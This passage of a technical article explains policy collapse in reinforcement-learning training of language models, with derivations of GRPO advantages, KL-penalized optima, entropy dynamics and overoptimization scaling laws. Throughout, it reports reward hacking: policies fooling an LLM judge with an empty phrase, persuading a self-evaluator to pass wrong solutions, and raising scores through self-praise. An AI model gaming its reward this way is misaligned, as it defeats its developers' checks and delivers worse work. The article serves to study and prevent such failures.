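# Policy collapse under learned rewards: length collapse, entropy collapse and language drift in RL-trained language models

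## What policy collapse is and how these models are trained

Policy collapse is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model loses most of its useful or varied output, usually within a short stretch of training. A language model's answers may shrink to a few words or run on to the length limit, the model may give nearly the same answer every time, or its text may drift away from anything a person would write or understand. For example, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reasoning questions and used a second language model to mark the answers. By the end, the trained model wrote little more than an empty opening phrase, which the second model still marked correct.

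The collapse in that run came from a flawed score. Other collapses come from the training algorithm, and some losses of variety are harmless. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model amounts to a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning calls this distribution the policy and writes it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's weights. Training starts from a model that already writes competent text and repeats one cycle, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail:

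1. The policy samples one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A scorer gives each response a reward, usually one number for the whole text.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average for that prompt. The difference is the advantage.
4. An update of the weights makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.
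5. The updated policy samples the next batch.

The update in step 4 has the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The update moves the weights in the direction that makes $y$ more probable, by an amount proportional to its advantage $A$. A negative $A$ reverses the direction.

The policy generates its own training data. A response it no longer samples cannot earn reward, so a policy that has narrowed has little chance to widen again. The simpler algorithms also give every token in a response the same advantage, so the filler in a good answer becomes more likely along with the step that solved the problem.

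### Where the reward comes from

Developers want responses to have a quality such as correctness or helpfulness, but they usually cannot compute it for every response, so they train on a substitute. The quality is called the true reward and the substitute is called the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) denotes them $r^*(x,y)$ and $\tilde r(x,y)$.

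A preference model learns its scores from human comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and a network learns a score $r$ such that

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own.

A process reward model grades a solution step by step. For step $s_i$ it estimates $r(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$, the probability that the step is correct given the prompt and the earlier steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) normalizes these grades and gives each token, as its training signal, the sum of the normalized grades from that point to the end of the solution.

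A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to grade responses. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, it takes a question $q$, a reference answer $a^*$ and a response $o$, and returns a verdict $J(q, a^*, o)$ of yes or no, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. A self-assessed reward comes from the policy itself. It may be the average log-probability the policy assigns to its own tokens, $\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, or the policy's output when prompted to judge whether its solution is correct.

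All of these are learned rewards, meaning that a trained model produces the number, and that model makes mistakes. A verifiable reward comes from an exact check. It is 1 if the final answer matches a known one or the program passes its tests, and 0 (in some systems −1) otherwise. The literature uses the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) loosely. Zhao and colleagues apply it to their judge because the judge uses a reference answer, but the judge can accept an empty phrase as correct, so its check is not exact.

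Wang and colleagues argue that a preference model reduces many human values to one number, an AI judge passes its blind spots on to the policy, and an exact check doesn't assess how the policy reached its answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it does nothing to keep the text before that answer readable.

### Advantages in GRPO

Much recent work on collapse uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network about as large as the policy to predict the reward, and takes the prediction as its baseline. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

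$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

Take four responses, of which one is right, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations from it are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625; their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. The right response therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they compute the standard deviation, as a worked example in the course documentation of the software company Hugging Face does. The same group then gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

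If all four responses earn the same reward, whether 1 or 0, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, with $k$ correct responses out of $G$, the update from one prompt is exactly

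$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of log-probability for the correct and the incorrect responses. An even split gives the largest multiplier. A prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$ yields a silent group with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight that is under 1 percent when $p$ is 0.5 and 66 percent when $p$ is 0.05. Over the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a dataset with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the silent share at 44 percent.

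Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the scale of the rewards, which is a problem when the rewards are learned. If a preference model scores four responses 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, they get the same advantages as in the exact check above, 1.73 and −0.58, even if the difference of 0.01 is noise. There is also a problem if a judge passes every response in a group, however empty. Every advantage is then zero, so the group's rewards do nothing to move the policy back toward real answers.

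### The KL penalty, clipping and entropy

Training against a preference model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It guards against overoptimization, in which the proxy reward goes on rising after true quality has peaked. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

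The objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the probability of a response under the policy and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, taken over responses sampled from the policy. It also serves as a measure of how far training has gone.

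The KL penalty can be too weak to prevent narrowing. Suppose the policy drops responses that account for nine tenths of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Each remaining response becomes ten times as likely, and the KL divergence is ln 10, about 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, so narrowing increases the training objective if it raises average reward by more than 0.23.

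Many RLVR systems leave out the penalty, as Lambert notes. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped it from *DAPO*, an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, arguing that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. They also used an exact check instead of a reward model because reward models are prone to hacking. Their argument for dropping the penalty is weaker when the reward is learned, because a policy that has moved far from its starting point may produce text unlike the text the reward model was trained on.

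Clipping restrains a single round of updates. PPO and GRPO can take several steps on one batch of responses. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability when the batch was new. The algorithm maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where clip holds $\rho$ inside the stated range. With $\varepsilon$ at the common value of 0.2, a token in a good response gets no further push once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a token in a bad response gets none once its probability has fallen by a fifth. The effect is uneven, as Yu and colleagues point out: a token at probability 0.01 may rise to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which is no ceiling.

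Clipping also does not limit how far the policy can move over many batches. A token whose probability rose by 20 percent on each of 25 successive batches would go from 0.01 to about 0.95. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so $\rho$ was 1 at each update and clipping never took effect.

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid \text{context}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid \text{context}),$$

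with the sum running over the vocabulary. Four equally likely tokens give ln 4, or 1.39. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Near zero, the policy is almost deterministic. Training logs usually show the average over all positions in the sampled responses.

### Three forms of collapse

Length collapse shows in the mean number of tokens per response and in the share of responses that reach the length limit. Both figures are needed because a batch that mixes very short responses with very long ones can have an ordinary mean. A fall in length alone is weak evidence of collapse. Yu and colleagues saw length stagnate or decline for considerable periods of training, and they read it together with accuracy on held-out problems. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of training models to reason more briefly, also considers both length and accuracy.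 It counts a run as collapsed when mean reasoning length is below a threshold (500 tokens for the mathematics benchmark MATH-500) and accuracy stays at least 5 percent below its peak for 200 steps or more.

Entropy collapse is a rapid drop in token entropy. Yu and colleagues saw it in their first PPO and GRPO runs, where the responses in some groups became nearly identical. Such responses tend to earn identical rewards, so entropy collapse increases the number of silent groups.

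Language drift is the movement of a trained agent's language away from human usage in grammar, word meaning or intelligibility. An outside language model, one that takes no part in the training, can measure part of it through the average log-likelihood per token,

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

which falls as the text becomes less like ordinary prose. Likelihood cannot settle whether the words still mean what they used to mean, since a fluent sentence may carry a private code. For that someone has to give the text to a reader, human or machine, and see whether the reader can act on it.

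### Reward hacking, optimization failure and harmless narrowing

None of these measurements identifies a cause. That takes a comparison between the proxy reward and some separate measure of the true reward.

| | Proxy reward | True reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | rises | falls or stays flat | may go either way |
| Optimization failure | falls | falls | may go either way |
| Harmless narrowing | rises | rises | falls |

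*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a clear case of reward hacking. The reward depended on an evaluator model's answers to questions about a solution, and in one experiment the policy was its own evaluator. When training continued long after held-out accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to get the evaluator to answer "Yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator known answers on as few as 1 percent of prompts prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the reward caused it.

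In optimization failure, the policy can degenerate even when the scorer is sound. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments in which agents act, reports both this and reward hacking. Training collapsed quickly when multi-turn records were expanded into many samples with a long shared beginning, which was a fault in how the data was constructed. In the reward hacking case, the policy learned to raise its score through self-praise.

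Harmless narrowing is common because learning a task normally means giving up bad answers. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found worse performance in runs with lower entropy throughout, but little difference between runs whose entropy diverged only in the final steps. *Long-MDR* (2026), which studies agents that carry out research tasks, counts a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only when the reward has also stopped rising. That rule suits a trustworthy reward, but it would miss a policy that narrows onto an exploit in a faulty one, because the policy's reward rises as its entropy falls.

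Some cases do not fit neatly into the table. Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often had little correlation with held-out accuracy, even though their reward was an exact check, and they attributed this to overfitting. A gap between training reward and held-out accuracy is therefore a reason to read the responses, but it does not by itself show reward hacking, which requires the policy to exploit an error in the proxy.

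It can happen with programmatic rewards too. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on program-checked rewards, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises inspecting the components of the reward first when this happens. A reward can also measure everything it covers accurately but leave out something that matters. If answers become more accurate while the reasoning before them becomes unreadable, the true reward has fallen only if readability was part of the goal.

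Researchers use the word "collapse" for all of these outcomes. Readers have to sort the results by this distinction before using them as evidence about learned rewards, and they often can't do so when a paper tracks only the training reward.

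## Optimization pressure and why a flawed reward can fail suddenly

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability of a flawed response at the optimum. A modest change in the penalty strength $\beta$ can raise that probability from 2 percent to 90 percent. Training moves toward this solution but often stops before reaching it, so the final policy also depends on the path training takes.

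### What the penalized objective selects

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The policy maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now multiply the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

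Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. With this in place of $r(y)$, the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Tan and Hong (2025) derive the same identity in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*. A policy's objective is below the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

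In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight.

If two responses have the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this to a checker that accepts some wrong answers. At the optimum, wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers as they did before training. On a problem that the model almost never solves, that share may already be close to 100 percent. Even then, a wrong answer becomes more likely relative to a correct one only if it scores higher.

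### Without a penalty, only the top scorers survive

If two responses differ in reward by $\Delta$, the best policy raises the probability of the higher-scoring one relative to the other by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For a difference of 0.1, the factor is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01. With no penalty, the objective is the average reward, and any probability on a lower-scoring response lowers it. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie.

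Korbak and colleagues say this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, so the unpenalized objective itself causes the loss of variety. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation or summarization, where they grant that a user may care only about the single best output. The distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most likely output is often poor.

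The type of reward affects whether the optimal policy gives only one response per prompt. An exact check gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so a policy that spreads its probability over many correct answers does as well as one that always gives the same answer. A preference model gives real-valued scores, which almost never tie, so the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even if the next best scores only slightly lower.

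Gradient training can narrow the policy even among tied answers. Li and colleagues show that, in a policy with separate parameters for each prompt, the log-ratio between two equally rewarded responses changes at a rate proportional to

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V),$$

where $V$ is the probability that the policy's answer passes. The more likely response pulls ahead until the policy passes every time. In a related model of GRPO, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find that the correct answer with the highest starting probability eventually displaces the other correct answers.

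### A rare exploit and a threshold

An exploit is a response that the proxy scores higher than its true quality warrants. Suppose the starting model produces a particular exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit scores one point higher than ordinary answers, which all score the same. The optimum formula then gives the following results, with KL divergence in nats (the unit based on natural logarithms).

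| $1/\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Exploit's share of responses | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 12 | 162,755 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 55% | 6.9 |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 90% | 12.1 |

If an ordinary answer has a true reward of 1 and the exploit has a true reward of 0, the expected true reward falls from 0.98 to 0.10 as $\beta$ goes from 0.1 to 0.0625. Someone who had tested only penalties of 0.1 or higher would have seen almost nothing wrong.

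At the optimum, the log-odds of the exploit are its starting log-odds plus $\Delta/\beta$. If its starting probability $p_0$ is small, the exploit makes up half of all responses when $\Delta/\beta$ is about $\ln(1/p_0)$. That threshold is 13.8 for an exploit that starts at one in a million, and 20.7 for one a thousand times rarer. Rarity therefore gives less protection than one might expect, because the threshold rises only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$.

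How sudden the failure looks depends on what it is plotted against. The last column of the table shows that the exploit's share rises almost linearly with KL divergence, by one percentage point for about every 0.14 nats.

### How an exploit grows during training

Models of training dynamics add time to this picture. The easiest to work with is natural-gradient training, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's distribution instead of the change in its weights. Tan and Hong solve it exactly. After training time $t$, the policy is

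$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}\, r(y)\right).$$

With a very small $\beta$, the exponent is $t\,r(y)$, so the log-odds of an exploit rise at a constant rate. With a larger $\beta$, the exponent levels off at $r(y)/\beta$, the optimum derived above. So in this model, longer training and a weaker penalty move the policy through the same sequence of distributions, and the penalty only determines where in that sequence the policy stops.

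Suppose the log-odds of the one-in-a-million exploit rise by 0.1 per step. They start at −13.8 and reach −4.6, a probability of 1 percent, after about 92 steps. Another 92 steps take them to +4.6, or 99 percent. In a run that samples 1,000 responses per step, a typical batch contains no exploit until about step 69. By step 138, half of the batch consists of exploits, even though the log-odds have risen at a constant rate.

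Language-model training uses plain gradients on a softmax policy, and these start more slowly. A rare response seldom appears in the sample, and the gradient of its probability is small as well. Rad and colleagues model GRPO with two classes of answer, good and bad. The probability $p$ of the bad class changes at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$ times the difference in average advantage between the classes. If the checker is perfect, dividing by the standard deviation turns this into $p^{1.5}(1-p)^{1.5}$. They derive the perfect-checker law for bad answers that die out, but with the sign reversed it describes an exploit that always outscores ordinary answers. Setting the speed in each model so that the rise from 1 to 99 percent takes 92 steps gives these waiting times for the one-in-a-million exploit:

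| Growth of the exploit's probability | Steps to reach 1% | Steps from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| $p(1-p)$, constant growth in log-odds | 92 | 92 |
| $p^{1.5}(1-p)^{1.5}$, GRPO with two clean reward levels | about 4,600 | 92 |
| $p^2(1-p)^2$, unscaled policy gradient | about 425,000 | 92 |

With plain gradients nearly the whole run passes before anything is visible, so the rise looks more abrupt.

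These simple models treat the exploit as one response with a fixed lead in reward, and they use average gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The wait of 425,000 steps is longer than most training runs, which suggests that exploits seen in practice start out more common than one in a million, or that updates on other responses make them more likely.

A competing response can also cause a long stable stretch. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports an experiment with three possible actions.

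With starting probabilities of 0.05 for the best action, 0.01 for the second and 0.94 for the third, training came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy first drifted to a suboptimal action and took more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. If the best-scoring action is an exploit, the run looks healthy and converged for thousands of iterations before the policy moves to the exploit.

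Mei and Osband (2026, *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*) trace such delays to actions with negative advantage, which reinforce the action that already dominates. They weight each gradient term by the action's advantage and by how improbable the action was, and prove that escape time then grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio. Their proofs cover small decision problems, not language models. A method that finds rare good answers faster would presumably also find rare exploits faster.

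When an exploit takes hold depends partly on chance, because a response earns no reward until it is sampled. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a response with zero starting probability stays at zero. If the exploit's probability is one in a million and each step samples 1,024 responses, the median wait for its first appearance is 677 steps. One run in ten sees it within about 100 steps, and one in ten still hasn't seen it after 2,200. Once it appears, it can be strongly reinforced. In a GRPO group of 16 where the other 15 responses tie, a single higher-scoring response gets an advantage of 3.87. Because the first appearance is random, *SimHack* (2026), a study of predicting reward hacking, treats onset under a given training recipe as a probability distribution rather than a fixed step.

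Training runs can end differently even without random sampling. Li and colleagues trained a very small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In one condition, the wrong answer was the same for every problem. They computed each update from exact probabilities rather than samples, but the wrong answer's final share of accepted answers still ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across ten random seeds.

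### Smooth overoptimization

The best-known measurements of a flawed reward show no sudden failure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people, because tracking true quality throughout training would have taken too many human judgments. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3-series policy against each proxy, mostly with PPO and no KL penalty, and recorded the gold score throughout training.

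The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ are fitted coefficients ($\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ has nothing to do with the penalty strength $\beta$). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1}$, with a height of $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d^*$. The curve is forgiving near the top. Overshooting $d^*$ by half loses 11 percent of the gain, and going twice as far loses 39 percent. The whole gain is gone at 2.7 times $d^*$, when the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak.

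For larger proxies, $\alpha$ barely changed and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell smoothly, so the peak was higher and came at a larger KL divergence. Policy size mattered less, and a policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They fixed the formula for this method, $d(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}} d)$, using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

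Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality to the policy leaving the range of text on which the proxy learned its scores. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. If the proxy were instead the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimization would increase both components in proportion to their variances. True reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy but would keep rising.

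A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so it worked like early stopping, as expected from the natural-gradient model above. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their hyperparameters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt KL penalties, which limit how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

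Still, how training reaches the optimum can matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) examines a schedule that replaces the reference model with the current policy after each stage of training. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ stages have the same optimum as one stage with penalty $\beta/k$. The proxy reward roughly matched this prediction, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets. Policies with similar proxy scores can therefore differ in quality, which a formula for the optimum cannot explain.

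The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) solve the optimum formula for the reward, $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ plus a constant, and fit the policy directly to human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a summarization dataset, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths. They measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Runs with weak penalties did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse.

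The 2022 formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the data do not show that the logarithmic form is the right one. Model size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues, and the smallest model deteriorated almost at once. This makes sense because in these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference comparisons that don't rule out collapse onto a response nobody has judged. Suppose one person prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen response C. A policy that splits its probability between A and B minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that puts all of it on C.

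A 2026 revision ties the safe amount of optimization to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

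where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so searching harder than the data can support brings no further gain. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of $M$. A hundred times more comparisons justify only 4.6 more nats.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3 percent. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root of $\log M$ specifically. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so their work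 leaves out all the dynamics described above.

The evidence is thinner for language-model judges. In a comparison of 16 configurations, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that peak quality rises with the size of both the policy and the judge. The study warns against reading this as a universal law because it used the same learned evaluator to choose checkpoints and did not repeat runs with different seeds.

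### Capability thresholds

Failures can also appear suddenly as the policy becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. Five proxies led to policies with low true reward. For four of those five, true reward fell abruptly at some model size, a sharp drop they call a phase transition.

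In one traffic task the true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was high average speed. Small policies merged the car onto the highway, which slowed traffic a little. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic flowing and raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. In the COVID task the proxy counted health and economic costs but left out political ones. Larger policies imposed restrictions much earlier, when there were few visible signs of infection. This kept both counted costs low but would have been hard to defend in public.

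A policy can exploit a proxy reward even if the proxy agrees with the true reward most of the time. In most of these tasks, the two were strongly and positively correlated, yet the policies still exploited the difference. Good behavior in a small model is also weak evidence that a large one will behave well, because the small model may be unable to carry out the exploit.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy and flagged it when the two differed greatly. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The detector based on average Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, scored 89 percent on one traffic task and 45 percent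 on the COVID task. One based on the range of distances within a run scored 88 percent on COVID but 57 percent on another traffic task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

These experiments used small networks in simulators, and the thresholds were in model size, not training steps. They show that a sharp drop can happen, but not how often it happens in language models.

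### When to expect a slow decline and when a sudden failure

Whether failure is gradual depends largely on how the proxy's scores are distributed over the model's possible responses. Suppose they follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Multiplying each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizing then shifts the whole curve up by $s^2/\beta$ without changing its shape, and the KL divergence from the original policy is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain in proxy reward is therefore $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which has no threshold. Each small increase in pressure moves the policy to responses that score slightly higher and were nearly as common before. If the proxy's errors also grow gradually, true reward levels off and then falls gradually, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

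A sudden failure requires an exploit that is rare at first, scores far higher than anything else the policy produces, and has no intermediate behaviors that would show up earlier. Such a failure can be very fast, as when one policy trained against a process reward model collapsed within five training steps.

Averaging over many questions produces a smooth curve that hides some jumps on individual questions. For a single question in the 2022 experiments, the gold score of the best-of-$n$ answer went from −0.52 at $n = 1$ to 0.48 at 10, −0.34 at 100 and 0.55 at 30,000. If each prompt has its own exploit and threshold, the average declines slowly even though each prompt fails abruptly. An exploit that works on every prompt, such as the empty opening phrase that Zhao and colleagues' judge accepted, can take over all of them at once.

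Shared weights make this more likely. In the multiplication experiment of Li and colleagues, the wrong answer began with about 13 percent of the accepted probability. When the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent, because the penalty for that answer on the other 63 problems carried over. When all 64 problems accepted it, the average share ended at 16 percent, and with three times the learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. The effect of sharing an answer disappeared when each problem had separate parameters.

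A KL budget chosen for smooth overoptimization may be far too large for an exploit of this kind. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithmic rule allows a budget of up to 12.6 nats. In the one-in-a-million example, that budget is enough for the exploit to make up 93 percent of the policy's responses.

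## Entropy collapse, and the loss of variety that entropy does not show

The optimal policy derived above shows where training is heading, but not how quickly variety disappears. Runs with an exact check and no KL penalty usually lose most of their entropy within a few hundred updates. The speed depends on which tokens each update makes more likely and how likely those tokens already were.

### How one update changes entropy

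A language model computes a score called a logit, $z(a)$, for every possible next token $a$, and turns the logits into probabilities with $\pi(a) \propto e^{z(a)}$. If an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z(a)$, the entropy in that context changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,[\log \pi(a) + H]\,\Delta z(a) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta z(a)\big).$$

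The sum is a covariance because the average of $\log \pi(a)$ is $-H$. Entropy falls when the update favors tokens that were already likely and rises when it favors unlikely ones.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combine this with a rule for how training moves the logits. Natural-gradient training moves each logit by the learning rate $\eta$ times the advantage, so

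$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big).$$

Ordinary policy-gradient training also multiplies each movement by the token's probability, replacing $A(a)$ with $\pi(a)A(a)$. The derivation assumes separate logits for every context, steps small enough for a first-order approximation, and an optimizer that follows the gradient directly. Real language models share weights across contexts, and their optimizers rescale the gradient.

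Take a context with two possible tokens, at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The common token always leads to a right answer (reward 1) and the rare one to a wrong answer (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.9, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, and they average to zero. The covariance is

$$0.9\,(-0.105)(0.1) + 0.1\,(-2.303)(-0.9) = 0.198,$$

and entropy changes by about $-0.198\,\eta$. If the rare token is the right one, the mean reward is 0.1, the advantages are −0.1 and +0.9, and entropy rises by the same amount. Under the ordinary policy gradient the change is $0.036\,\eta$ in either direction.

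On problems a model can mostly solve, its confident choices tend to be right, so reinforcing correct choices lowers entropy. Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance between the model's confidence in a response and its correctness stayed positive throughout training. It was largest early, when entropy fell fastest, and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones.

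A few tokens accounted for much of the effect. At the first training step, tokens contributed an average of 0.003 to the covariance, but the top 0.02 percent averaged 5.65. Cui and colleagues could change how entropy evolved throughout training by restraining the updates on between one token in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

### Accuracy and entropy along a run

Entropy and accuracy move together closely enough that Cui and colleagues fitted a formula to the relation:

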